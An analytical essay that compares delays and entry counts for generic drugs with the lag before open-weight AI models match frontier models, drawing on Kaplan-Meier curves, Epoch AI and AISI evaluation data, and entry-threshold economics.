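Generics often arrive later than they legally could. Watson (2009), in *European Commission berates drug industry for delays in access to generics*, reports on an inquiry covering drugs that lost exclusivity in 17 European countries between 2000 and 2007. Patients waited more than seven months after patents expired for a cheaper generic. This is a weighted average, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *European Commission Publishes the Final Report on Its Pharmaceutical Sector Inquiry*, and the Commission estimated that immediate entry could have raised the savings from generics by up to 20%. The European Commission's *Pharmaceutical Sector Inquiry Final Report* (2009) describes a list of 128 top-selling substances in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, so the wait for less popular medicines may have been longer.

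The European Commission partly blamed the conduct of brand companies, but some of the delay may have come from the time it takes to prepare a copy. Until 2005, Europe had no common rule allowing generic makers to develop and test their products before a patent expired, according to the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Pharmaceutical Sector Inquiry Report* (2009). Some companies did this work in countries where the patent had already ended or never existed. American law has allowed such early testing since 1984, so a generic can be ready on the day protection ends.

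Canada's delay appears longer. Lexchin (2021), in *Time to Marketing of Generic Drugs After Patent Expiration in Canada*, examined 121 drugs whose patents expired between July 2014 and October 2020. Only 29 (24%) had a generic by December 2020. On average, those 29 had been on sale for 8.08 years when their patents expired, and their generics arrived 1.53 years later, 9.61 years in total. None of the 25 biological products (medicines made in living cells) had a copy, but excluding them raises the share with a generic only to 30%.

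The 24% and the 1.53 years are provisional. Some of the 92 drugs without a generic have probably gained one since Lexchin searched the database, which would raise both figures. A drug whose patent expired at the end of October 2020 had only about six weeks to attract a generic before the search, and the longest delay the study could record was about six and a half years. A Kaplan-Meier curve would have used the data from drugs followed only briefly, but the study reports only averages and counts.

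In *Does NICE influence the adoption and uptake of generics in the UK?*, Serra-Sastre, Bianchi and colleagues (2020) followed 60 active ingredients whose patents ended between 2003 and 2012. By the end of 2013, 41 had a generic. The estimated probability of generic entry was about 25 percentage points lower for ingredients that had no generic in the year their patent ended. Each further year raised the probability by only 3.8 points, so at that rate it would take six or seven years to make up the difference.

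The lower rate of generic entry among drugs that have gone longer without a generic does not show that lateness itself deters generic makers. The study's measure of delay covers every drug that had no generic by the end of the study, so it partly restates the result it is supposed to explain. The pattern can also arise because the drugs most attractive to generic makers tend to get generics first. For example, suppose the patents on 100 drugs end on the same day. Half the drugs are attractive targets, each with an 80% chance of getting a generic in any year, and half are unattractive, with a 5% chance. In the first year, 42.5% of the drugs get generics, on average. Most of those still without one are unattractive, so the rate among the remaining drugs falls to 18% in the second year and 8% in the third, even though no single drug's chances have changed.

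The British sales figures support this reading. All 17 ingredients with above-average sales in the year before expiry (more than £56 million) got a generic. Of the 19 that did not, 12 had sales of less than £1 million. Whatever the reason for the falling hazard, a drug that has gone several years without protection and without a generic is unlikely to get one in the next year.

### Drugs that nobody copies

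Feldman, Alsaffar and Sakib (2026), in *Modification patents across multiple NDAs in pharmaceutical protections*, studied 203 drugs, including some that had no generic. They looked at the patents that companies obtained for later changes to these drugs, such as a new kind of pill, a new use or a new injector. On average, each drug had five of these modification patents, which extended its patent protection by 10.9 years. A third of the drugs, 68, had no approved generic by September 2025. The researchers excluded four of those because their main patents had not yet expired, and sorted the other 199 drugs in the sample by when the first generic was approved.

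| First generic approved | Drugs | Median time from main patent's expiry to generic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the main patent expired | 53 | 6.6 years before expiry |
| After the main patent, before the last modification patent | 69 | 2 years |
| After all patents had expired | 13 | 4.1 years |
| None by August 2025 | 64 | 13.1 years so far |

For all 199 drugs, the median time from the main patent's expiry to the first generic was 2.3 years, much less than the added patents allowed on paper. This calculation treats the 64 drugs without a generic as if one had arrived in August 2025. That would seriously distort a mean, but it affects a median less because most of those drugs were already far more than 2.3 years past the patent's expiry, so their exact waits don't change the median.

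The researchers suspect that many of the 64 reflect product hopping, in which a brand company moves patients to a new version shortly before generics of the old one arrive. Pharmacists then have no prescriptions for the old version that they could fill with the generic. But the study does not compare the drugs' sales, and the British results suggest that some may sell too little to be worth copying. The sample also includes only active ingredients with more than one approved version, about 30% of those in the researchers' database, so the share without a generic may differ for other drugs.

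Some drugs have no approved generic even though no patent or exclusivity still protects them. The FDA publishes a *List of Off-Patent, Off-Exclusivity Drugs without an Approved Generic* and updates it twice a year to encourage applications. PharmaCompass' *FDA’s December 2025 OPOE list features 784 prescription drugs, 73 OTC drugs* (2026) reports 784 prescription products on it, 296 of them injectables. The list counts each strength of a medicine separately, so it includes fewer than 784 different prescription medicines.

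The waits therefore have a shape that no single average can describe. For years after launch the hazard is close to zero. It jumps around a date that observers can often estimate in advance from patent listings, data exclusivity and lawsuits, and then sinks as the attractive drugs leave the pool, until what remains is a group that may never get a generic. Statisticians describe such a pattern with a curve that levels off above zero:

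S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

Here p is the share of drugs that never get a generic, and S₀(t) is the curve for the rest.

A forecast that ignores the drugs that never get a generic can be much too high. Suppose that 30% of new drugs never get one, and that waits for the other 70% follow a bell curve with an average of 13.5 years and a standard deviation of 3.6 years, the figures for American drugs first copied in 2009–2010. Someone who had studied only copied drugs would give a new drug an 83% chance of having a generic within 17 years. The correct figure is 0.7 × 83%, or 58%.

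## How long a frontier model goes unmatched

AI models have no approval dates, so analysts use different start and end dates to measure how long a frontier model goes unmatched. Depending on the dates they choose, the lag for the same models can be two months or most of a year.

### Four measures of the delay

- The score gap is the difference in score between the best frontier model and the best follower model on the same day.
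- The lag at release is how long before a follower's release date the frontier first stood at the follower's level.
- The current lag is how long before today the frontier first stood at the level of the best follower model now available.
- The time to match runs forward, from a frontier model's release until the first follower model equals it.

Raschka provides figures for the first three. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version. For each major open-weight release, he counts back from the day the weights became public to the first day a closed model matched or exceeded its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

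| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Amazon Ergo (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| Score gap to Fable 5.2 | 31 | 45 |
| Weights public | 4 November | 1 December |
| First closed model at that level | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Current lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days even though the model had not changed. The current lag grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Ergo's two figures are almost the same only because Ergo was two days old.

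The same data also give an estimate of how long Fable 5 went unmatched. Fable 5 must have scored less than 337, or it would have been the first closed model at Kimi's level. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore passed it on 4 November. If no other open model had passed it sooner, Fable 5 went unmatched for 148 days, although Kimi was 64 days behind at release.

The measured lag also depends on the index. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, counting from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. The research group Epoch AI scores R1 above o1-preview. On its index, the first closed model above R1 was o1, released only 34 days before R1.

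### Epoch's daily average

In May 2026, Epoch AI published an average lag for open-weight models, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The day's lag is the time since that date, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

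Ignoring statistical uncertainty, the best open model on 1 March 2026 was Kimi K2.5, with 148.22 points. GPT-5 (150.00) and every later leader had scored higher. Kimi K2.5 scored just above the leader before GPT-5, OpenAI's o3-pro (148.13), which held the lead until 6 August 2025. The lag on 1 March was therefore 207 days.

A slightly different set of benchmark results would give slightly different index scores. To measure how much this matters, Epoch uses the bootstrap, a method that draws random samples from its full set of benchmark scores, allowing the same score to appear more than once, and recalculates the index for each sample. If the open model beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.

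This rule makes matching easy for followers. An open model that beat a closed one in 60 samples out of 1,000 and lost in the other 940 would count as a match. If Kimi K2.5 matched both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro under this rule, but not Gemini 3 Pro, its lag on 1 March would fall from 207 days to 104.

With the 5% rule, the average lag is four months. Epoch says it would be six months if the open model had to score higher. The scores in Epoch's published table, taken at face value, give about seven months.

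The rule makes a match easier when the data are noisier, as did the significance test that the FDA gave up for generics. If Epoch ran fewer benchmarks on each model, its scores would be less certain and open models would appear closer behind. The rule suits someone who wants to know how long closed models have been clearly ahead, but the strict figure is better for a buyer who wants to know when an open model became as good.

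Epoch says even its own estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading labs do not always release their best models.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months. Its later estimate of four months is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the earlier figure covers almost three years, from January 2023, and the later one covers five months. Epoch also revises its scores as results come in. In the October table, the June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 at its highest setting by 146.1 points to 144.2, but by May o3 led by 147.3 to 146.7. The average score gap rose only from about seven points to eight, and the 90% confidence interval for the later gap is seven to eleven.

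### Waiting times for 17 leading models

Times to match can be worked out from the scores and dates in Epoch's May table, though Epoch does not publish them. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, 17 models set a new record on the index when they came out, counting only the better model when one developer released two record-breaking models on the same day. For each, the next table gives the wait until an open-weight model scored at least as high, and the wait until any model from another developer did, open or closed. Where the wait had not ended by 28 May 2026, the table shows the time elapsed with a "more than" sign.

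| Leader | Released | Score | Wait for an open-weight match | Wait for a match by any other developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.96 | 497 days (Llama 3.1 405B) | 338 days (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | 127.78 | 159 days (Llama 3.1 405B) | 88 days (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.91 | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) | 38 days (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 175 days (Phi-4) | 84 days (o1-mini) |
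| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.68 | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.83 | 220 days (Qwen3-235B) | 98 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 145.07 | 122 days (Qwen3-235B) | 22 days (o3) |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.27 | 286 days (Kimi K2.5) | 84 days (Grok 4) |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.13 | 231 days (Kimi K2.5) | 161 days (Gemini 3 Pro) |
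| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 256 days (Kimi K2.6) | 103 days (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.21 | 195 days (Kimi K2.6) | 42 days (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.45 | > 191 days | 23 days (GPT-5.2) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.19 | > 168 days | 56 days (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.89 | > 112 days | 14 days (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 156.63 | > 98 days | 14 days (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
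| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.73 | > 84 days | > 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 159.35 | > 35 days | > 35 days |

No open model had matched the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 after 168 days either. It came out on the same day as the Pro version with 153.72 points.

Eleven of the 17 waits for an open-weight match had ended, and the other six are censored. The Kaplan-Meier method, also used for the drugs, gives the following curve.

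| Days since release | Models at risk | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 16 | 94% |
| 122 | 12 | 86% |
| 130 | 11 | 78% |
| 159 | 10 | 70% |
| 175 | 8 | 62% |
| 195 | 6 | 51% |
| 220 | 5 | 41% |
| 231 | 4 | 31% |
| 256 | 3 | 21% |
| 286 | 2 | 10% |
| 497 | 1 | 0% |

The median wait for an open-weight model to match a leading model is 220 days, and no leader had a match in the first ten weeks.

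This curve falls to zero, whereas the curve for drugs levels off because some drugs never get a generic. The difference arises partly because an index ranks all models on one scale, so a follower that passes a new leader also passes every older one. Kimi K2.5 ended the waits for o3 and o3-pro on the same day, and Llama 3.1 405B ended three waits at once. A generic of one drug doesn't end the wait for any other drug. Because one model release can end several waits, the 11 completed waits came from only six open-weight releases, so they contain less independent information than 11 drug launches would.

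### How firm the waits are

Some of the waits depend on tiny differences in score. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 149.94, just 0.06 below GPT-5, and came out 13 days before Kimi K2.6. The uncertainty range for GPT-5's score is 146.4 to 157.6. Kimi K2.5 beat o3-pro by only 0.09. If open models scoring up to one point lower counted as matches, the median wait would fall from 220 days to 182, and the wait for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall from 175 days to 33.

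The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. The waits above are counted from the release of the version that Epoch scored. For o3, the table also lists a publication date of 20 December 2024, four months before the release. Counted from that date, the wait was 403 days.

Missing scores could make the waits look longer than they were. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, has no score in the table, so the table does not show whether any of the six censored waits ended that day.

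Later evidence fits the curve fairly well. The preliminary Epoch score used by scaling01 placed Kimi K3 above GPT-5.3 Codex. If that score holds, and if Moonshot published K3's weights by 27 July 2026 as promised, an open-weight model had matched Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex within 251, 228 and 172 days of their respective releases.

### Why the waits are longer than the average lag

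Most of the difference between the median wait of seven months and the average lag of four comes from Epoch's 5% rule, since a wait ends only when an open model scores at least as high as the frontier model. Without that rule, the lag is six or seven months.

Another reason is that the frontier moves up in steps, and a follower usually lands between two of them. Kimi K2.5 was better than o3-pro and worse than GPT-5. Its lag at release runs back to GPT-5, the first closed model above it, which had come out 173 days earlier. But Kimi K2.5 did not match GPT-5. The best model it did match was o3-pro, which had come out 58 days before GPT-5, so the wait for o3-pro was 173 + 58 = 231 days. In general,

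time to match = lag at release + time between the matched model's release and the release of the first closed model above the follower

The formula applies to each older leader that the follower passes for the first time. For o3, released 113 days before GPT-5, the wait was 173 + 113 = 286 days. The two measures differ more when frontier releases are further apart.

The lag is also an average over days, including the days just after a new open model comes out, when it is lowest. The two figures cover different periods, because the waits go back to 2023 and include the 497 days for GPT-4. Leaving out GPT-4 would make little difference to the median but would lower the average completed wait from 213 days to 185.

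Only one of the 11 completed waits, the one for GPT-4o, was shorter than four months, so a forecaster who used the four-month average as the typical wait for a new frontier model would be too early in most cases.

### Closed rivals

Other closed developers catch up much sooner. The median wait for a match by any other developer is 84 days. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the lead passed back and forth between Google and OpenAI, and rivals matched four leading models in a row after 23, 56, 14 and 14 days. DeepSeek-R1 is the only open model that was the first from another developer to match a leading model.

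Copying cannot explain some of these short waits. Two weeks is too little time to train a model in response to a rival's release, so Google must have been well into developing Gemini 3.1 Pro before GPT-5.3 Codex came out. The wait is the time between releases by two companies working in parallel. Generic makers can also prepare before launch, but they start from a finished product whose composition they know.

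For an investor, the relevant figure is the time until the first rival catches up, typically about three months, because that ends the lead that lets a developer charge a premium price. A security planner worried about models that anyone can modify needs the open-weight column, where the typical wait is more than twice as long.

### Lags by subject

A general index averages skills that may spread at different speeds. Cybersecurity has the most detailed separate estimates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models released in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

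One test set has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

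The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of these is a corporate network with about 20 machines, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out.

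AISI puts the lag in these results at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure describes GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the network attack. AISI considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them, and because it cannot tell whether a model stops for lack of a hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than they appear.

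The evidence for this narrowing is thin, consisting of two models in 2026 and internal tests from 2025. It also doesn't cover Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat these jumps.

Other estimates are at the upper end of AISI's range or give no number of months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model in October 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long attacks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at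 the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first in July. That suggests a lag of about half a year for a first success, although the best closed models remain much more reliable on the hardest attacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that the British and American tests of Kimi K3 fit the four-to-seven-month pattern. Those tests found a large difference in performance, but they can't show how many months behind a model is when it succeeds at none of 41 tasks, so it might be five months behind or fifteen.

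There are fewer estimates outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI tests how well models reason about photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. The lag also depends on how small the matching model has to be. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

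The ability to complete long tasks may spread more slowly. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?*, the analysis of 17 benchmarks, cites METR's result for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2. Its time horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier. This is only one comparison, and METR has since replaced the method it used.

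Mozilla says in its report on open-source AI that open models are now only 3% behind the best closed ones. Shrivastava (2026) gives the figure as an average of 3.3 percentage points across leading benchmarks and says closed models still lead on long documents and complex multi-step tasks. Converting this score gap into months requires knowing how fast frontier scores have been rising.

GLM-5.2's lag depended on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it just over three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. It was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven on AISI's network attack. A planner who wants to know when a particular ability will be freely available should use a lag measured on that ability and expect it to be longer than the general one.

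### Chinese and American developers

The lag between open and closed models is now almost the same as the lag between China and the United States. In Epoch's table, the first two open models to match a leader were American, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Every one since January 2025 has been Chinese, and no Chinese closed model matched a leader sooner than the open ones did. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max came closest, passing GPT-5 on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6. China therefore took 256 days to match GPT-5, the same as open models did.

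US government testers at CAISI also found Chinese models behind the leading American ones. They judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but it still trailed the leading American models and was only a modest improvement on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, a longer lag than most general indexes show.

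Among open-weight models, the order is reversed. Raschka puts the Chinese leader about three months ahead of the American one in December 2026. The lead had been larger in May, when the best American open-weight model with a score in Epoch's table was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8 points. A Chinese open model had passed that score exactly a year earlier. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, had no score, so the true lead may have been less than a year.

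### A frontier that moves

A brand drug contains the same molecule in year 14 as it did at launch, so a generic maker has caught up for good once its copy is on sale. Newer medicines may appear for the same disease, but they do not change what the generic has to match.

An AI developer keeps replacing its product while others copy it. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was 7.73 points behind the leader on 1 January 2026 and 7.75 points behind on 28 May. Open models and the frontier had each gained about five points in that time.

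The strict lag fell from 261 days to 192 over the same period, although the score gap did not change. The lag is roughly the score gap divided by the frontier's speed, so the same gap represents less time when the frontier climbs faster. Someone tracking only the lag would have concluded that open models were catching up, even though they were no closer in score.

All 11 leaders released before November 2025 had been matched by an open-weight model by the end of May 2026, yet no open model had led the index on any day since GPT-4 came out. To take the lead, an open model has to match the current leader before another closed model passes it. The typical leader in the table held first place for about eight weeks, and the shortest wait for an open-weight match was ten weeks. That wait was for GPT-4o, which lost the lead to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33 days before Llama 3.1 405B matched it.

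Followers could copy faster and still never take the lead. If a new leader appeared every two months and a free model matched each one three months after its release, the free models would never be first, because the next leader would already be a month old by then. yaroslavvb describes a real example in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

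The drug comparison works best for a fixed level of capability. GPT-5's performance in August 2025 corresponds to a brand drug, and the 256 days that followed correspond to the drug's period of market exclusivity. The length of this period matters to a security planner who fears one specific ability, because an attacker who needs only the skills of last year's best model is unaffected by later advances at the frontier. It matters much less to a company that sells access to the best current model, because even if its old model is fully copied, as a brand drug is, most of its revenue may by then come from a newer one.

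## How many copies appear

One premise of the drug comparison is that more lucrative originals attract more copies.

### The decision to enter

A generic maker has to develop its copy, test it and apply for approval before it earns anything from it. It goes ahead only if it expects its share of the market's profits to exceed these costs.

In this example with invented numbers, entering the market costs $1 million and sellers split the patients equally. A lone seller earns $200 per patient over the life of the product, and competition lowers that amount.

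| Sellers | Profit per patient | Patients needed for all to break even | Patients per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | $160 | 12,500 | 6,250 |
| 3 | $125 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | $100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

Four sellers need eight times as many patients as one. The number of sellers rises with the size of the market, but more slowly.

Economists call the market sizes in the third column entry thresholds. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, estimated them for five trades in 202 isolated American towns. They chose towns at least 20 miles from the nearest place with 1,000 people, so that residents had few other sellers. They counted firms using telephone books and trade lists. A town needed about 500 people to support one pharmacy or tire dealer, and 700 to 900 to support one doctor or dentist.

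Later entrants usually needed more customers each. In one version of the estimates, two pharmacies needed 1.68 times as many people per pharmacy as one did. The third pharmacy raised the number of people needed per pharmacy by another 55%, the fourth by 16% and the fifth by 9%. Five pharmacies therefore needed about 3.3 times as many people per pharmacy as one did, or about 16 times as many in total. Five plumbers needed about six times as many people in total as one.

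Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that most of the change in competition comes with the second and third firms. Grant, Kesternich and colleagues dispute this in *Market Size and Competition*, because in standard models the threshold ratios do not consistently track the strength of competition. The thresholds can still be used to estimate how many sellers a market of a given size supports.

### Which firms apply, and when they arrive

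Unlike small-town dentists, generic makers apply without knowing how many rivals have applied or when the FDA will approve each one. Reiffen and Ward's *Generic Drug Industry Dynamics* (2002) compares this to a lottery. Firms approved early earn a good return, while late ones probably lose money, so firms keep applying until the average applicant breaks even.

The two economists studied 32 drugs that lost their patents in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Each extra $1 million of expected generic profit attracted about 1.8 more applicants, which implies that an application cost roughly $550,000. After investigators discovered in 1989 that some firms had obtained approvals by fraud, the FDA examined applications more strictly. Each extra $1 million then attracted 0.94 more applicants, implying a cost of about $1.07 million. At these rates, a drug with $5.9 million of expected profit, the sample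 average, would attract about 11 applicants before the change and five or six after it.

Firms also entered faster where they expected more profit. For the average drug, the model gives these odds:

| Months after patent expiry | No generic | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 46% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 16% | 56% | 24% | 4% |
| 6 | 4% | 33% | 40% | 23% |

After two years, the chance of at least five generics is about 65%. This estimate comes from a model that explains only about 39% of the variation in the number of approved firms, and its sample includes only drugs that attracted generics. Reiffen and Ward note that in another economist's sample, 65% of the drugs had low revenue and no generic entrant.

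In *Entry Decisions in the Generic Pharmaceutical Industry*, Scott Morton (1997) used every generic approval from 1984 to 1994 to predict which firms would enter which markets. Larger markets drew more entrants. Firms with experience of a drug or type of therapy could prepare an application more cheaply and were more likely to enter. They also preferred markets that resembled their existing ones in revenue and in the share of sales to hospitals. The published version, Scott Morton (1999), adds that firms benefit from specialising because profits fall sharply when too many enter the same market.

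### Seller counts

The best recent counts come from *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025) by ASPE, the policy research office of the US health department. It covers 446 drugs that got their first generic between 2007 and 2019, using prescriptions paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. The table gives the average number of generic sellers per drug in the three years after the first generic arrived.

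| Medicare patients using the drug each month | First generic 2007–2011 | 2012–2015 | 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 to 14,999 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 15,000 or more | 9.9 | 7.6 | 9.1 |

Larger markets have more sellers in all three periods, with about three in small markets and close to ten in large ones. But 60% of the drugs are in small markets, so a forecaster who is thinking of best-selling drugs will expect too many copies. The counts include firms that only repackage or relabel another company's pills, so the number of manufacturers is lower.

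Conti and Berndt (2019), in *Four Facts Concerning Competition in U.S. Generic Prescription Drug Markets*, found a median of two or three manufacturers per drug between 2004 and 2016 across all American drugs that had lost their protection. This count includes the brand company where it still sold the drug. ASPE's averages are higher partly because its sample leaves out drugs that no generic maker copied.

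Besides market size, published quality standards are also associated with the number of generic makers. The US Pharmacopeia publishes standards that set out the tests a medicine must pass for identity, strength and purity. *Association between US Pharmacopeia (USP) monograph standards* (Murimi-Worstell, Ballreich and colleagues, 2019) covers 982 drugs, 40% of which had such a standard for the finished product. Drugs with a standard averaged 7.2 generic makers, compared with 1.7 for the others. Most of that difference reflected other traits, such as sales and age. After allowing for these, drugs whose standard came out before the first generic had about 1.5 times as many makers.

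Drugs with a standard did not get copies sooner. Murimi-Worstell and colleagues measured the time between the second and third generic approvals, because lawsuits and the 180-day exclusivity can distort the timing of earlier ones. The median was 180 days for drugs with a standard and 163 days for drugs without one, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. Once a drug has two generics, the third typically follows in about half a year.

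### Why sellers leave

The number of sellers also falls. In Conti and Berndt's data, about 2% of generic sellers left their market each quarter, or roughly 8% a year, while about 3% each quarter were new. Many earned little by staying. In 2016, the median maker earned about $1.5 million a year from a product, and a quarter earned $110,000 or less. Generic companies have also paid annual fees to the FDA since 2013, and Conti and Berndt suspect the fees made some products not worth selling.

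Low profit margins are a leading reason why manufacturers stop making a drug, according to *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Discontinuations in the United States rose from 106 in 2024 to 170 in 2025, and the average shortage in 2025 had lasted 5.3 years. A firm that stops making a drug can keep its FDA approval and return later, but it needs a factory, ingredients and a price that covers their cost.

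### Developers that train their own models

Rivals can enter an AI market in two ways. A developer can train its own model to be as capable as the original, or a company can host an open-weight model that someone else trained and sell access to it.

Few companies train frontier AI models. Epoch AI's May 2026 table gives a minimum count of the developers that had reached each of four capability levels by 28 May, including the first to get there.

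| Level | First reached | Developers | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | At least 3 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | At least 5 | Those three, Moonshot and Alibaba |
| o3 | April 2025 | At least 7 | Those five, Elon Musk's xAI and Z.ai |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | At least 10 | Those seven, DeepSeek, Meta and Microsoft |

The counts include only developers whose models led the index, were among the first to match a leader, or narrowly missed doing so. Epoch had not scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so DeepSeek probably belongs in a higher row.

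These numbers resemble the seller counts for drugs, but they can't be used to test the premise in the same way. Later models also pass the older capability levels, so the count for each level keeps growing whether or not that level was lucrative. Because customers move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, no one can compare a small market for one with a large market for the other.

As a rough test, the overall market counts against the premise that the number of sellers simply follows revenue. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue since May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If the premise held, dozens of developers would be competing at the frontier, but Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, counted only four substantial providers of closed models.

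Fixed costs probably explain the difference. A generic maker runs much the same blood test whether the drug earns $5 million a year or $5 billion, so a bigger market leaves room for more firms. In AI, a bigger market gives each developer a reason to spend more on training, so the next entrant has to spend more too. It must also pay again for each new generation of models.

### Companies that host someone else's model

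A host downloads a model's published weights, runs them on its own or rented chips, and charges for the output. It avoids the cost of training and doesn't need a regulator's approval. All hosts of a model start from the same weights, so they resemble generic manufacturers more closely than rival developers do. The original developer often sells access too, like a brand company that stays in the market after its patent ends.

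AI models differ from generic drugs in how quickly copies can appear. Generic makers spend two to three years preparing to sell, while a host can start offering a model soon after its weights appear. A copy also doesn't need a seller, since a company or an attacker with enough chips can run the model privately.

Hosting is already a large business. Cloutier and colleagues report that the host Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's own API handled at the end of March.

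Hosts are harder to count than generic drug makers because there is no official list of them like the FDA's. Tunguz's price comparison includes two sellers of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek itself and Together AI, but there may be more. A host has to keep expensive chips busy, so its decision to offer a model probably depends on demand for that model. Popular models should attract many hosts, and most others few or none.

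### Many releases, few users

Lambert calls adoption of open models "brutally concentrated". He writes that in 2025 the number of open-weight models with impressive scores grew far beyond what the market could absorb, and only the most successful found users. Many customers set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough, so a newcomer's chance of getting a trial shrinks each month. He expects many small and mid-sized developers to retreat into niches or change their business. Even Alibaba's Qwen family, the default for much academic research, trails rivals in use among the largest models.

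Generic drug sales are also concentrated among a few makers. Reiffen and Ward cite a finding that even in markets with more than ten generic makers, the top two sold over 60% of the units on average. In Conti and Berndt's figures for 2016, the mean revenue per maker and product was about ten times the median. An investor who judges competition by the number of copies will overstate it in both AI and generic drugs.

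### Why companies give weights away

A developer that publishes its model's weights comes close to giving its product to rivals for free, which a generic drug maker never does with an approved product. Developers could have several reasons to do this.

Publicity is one reason to publish a model's weights. According to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Chinese open-weight developers need investors and users to believe that they are keeping up with the frontier. Strong open releases support that belief. Developers can also publish weights without giving up all sales. Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of the model's release and was the only seller until they appeared.

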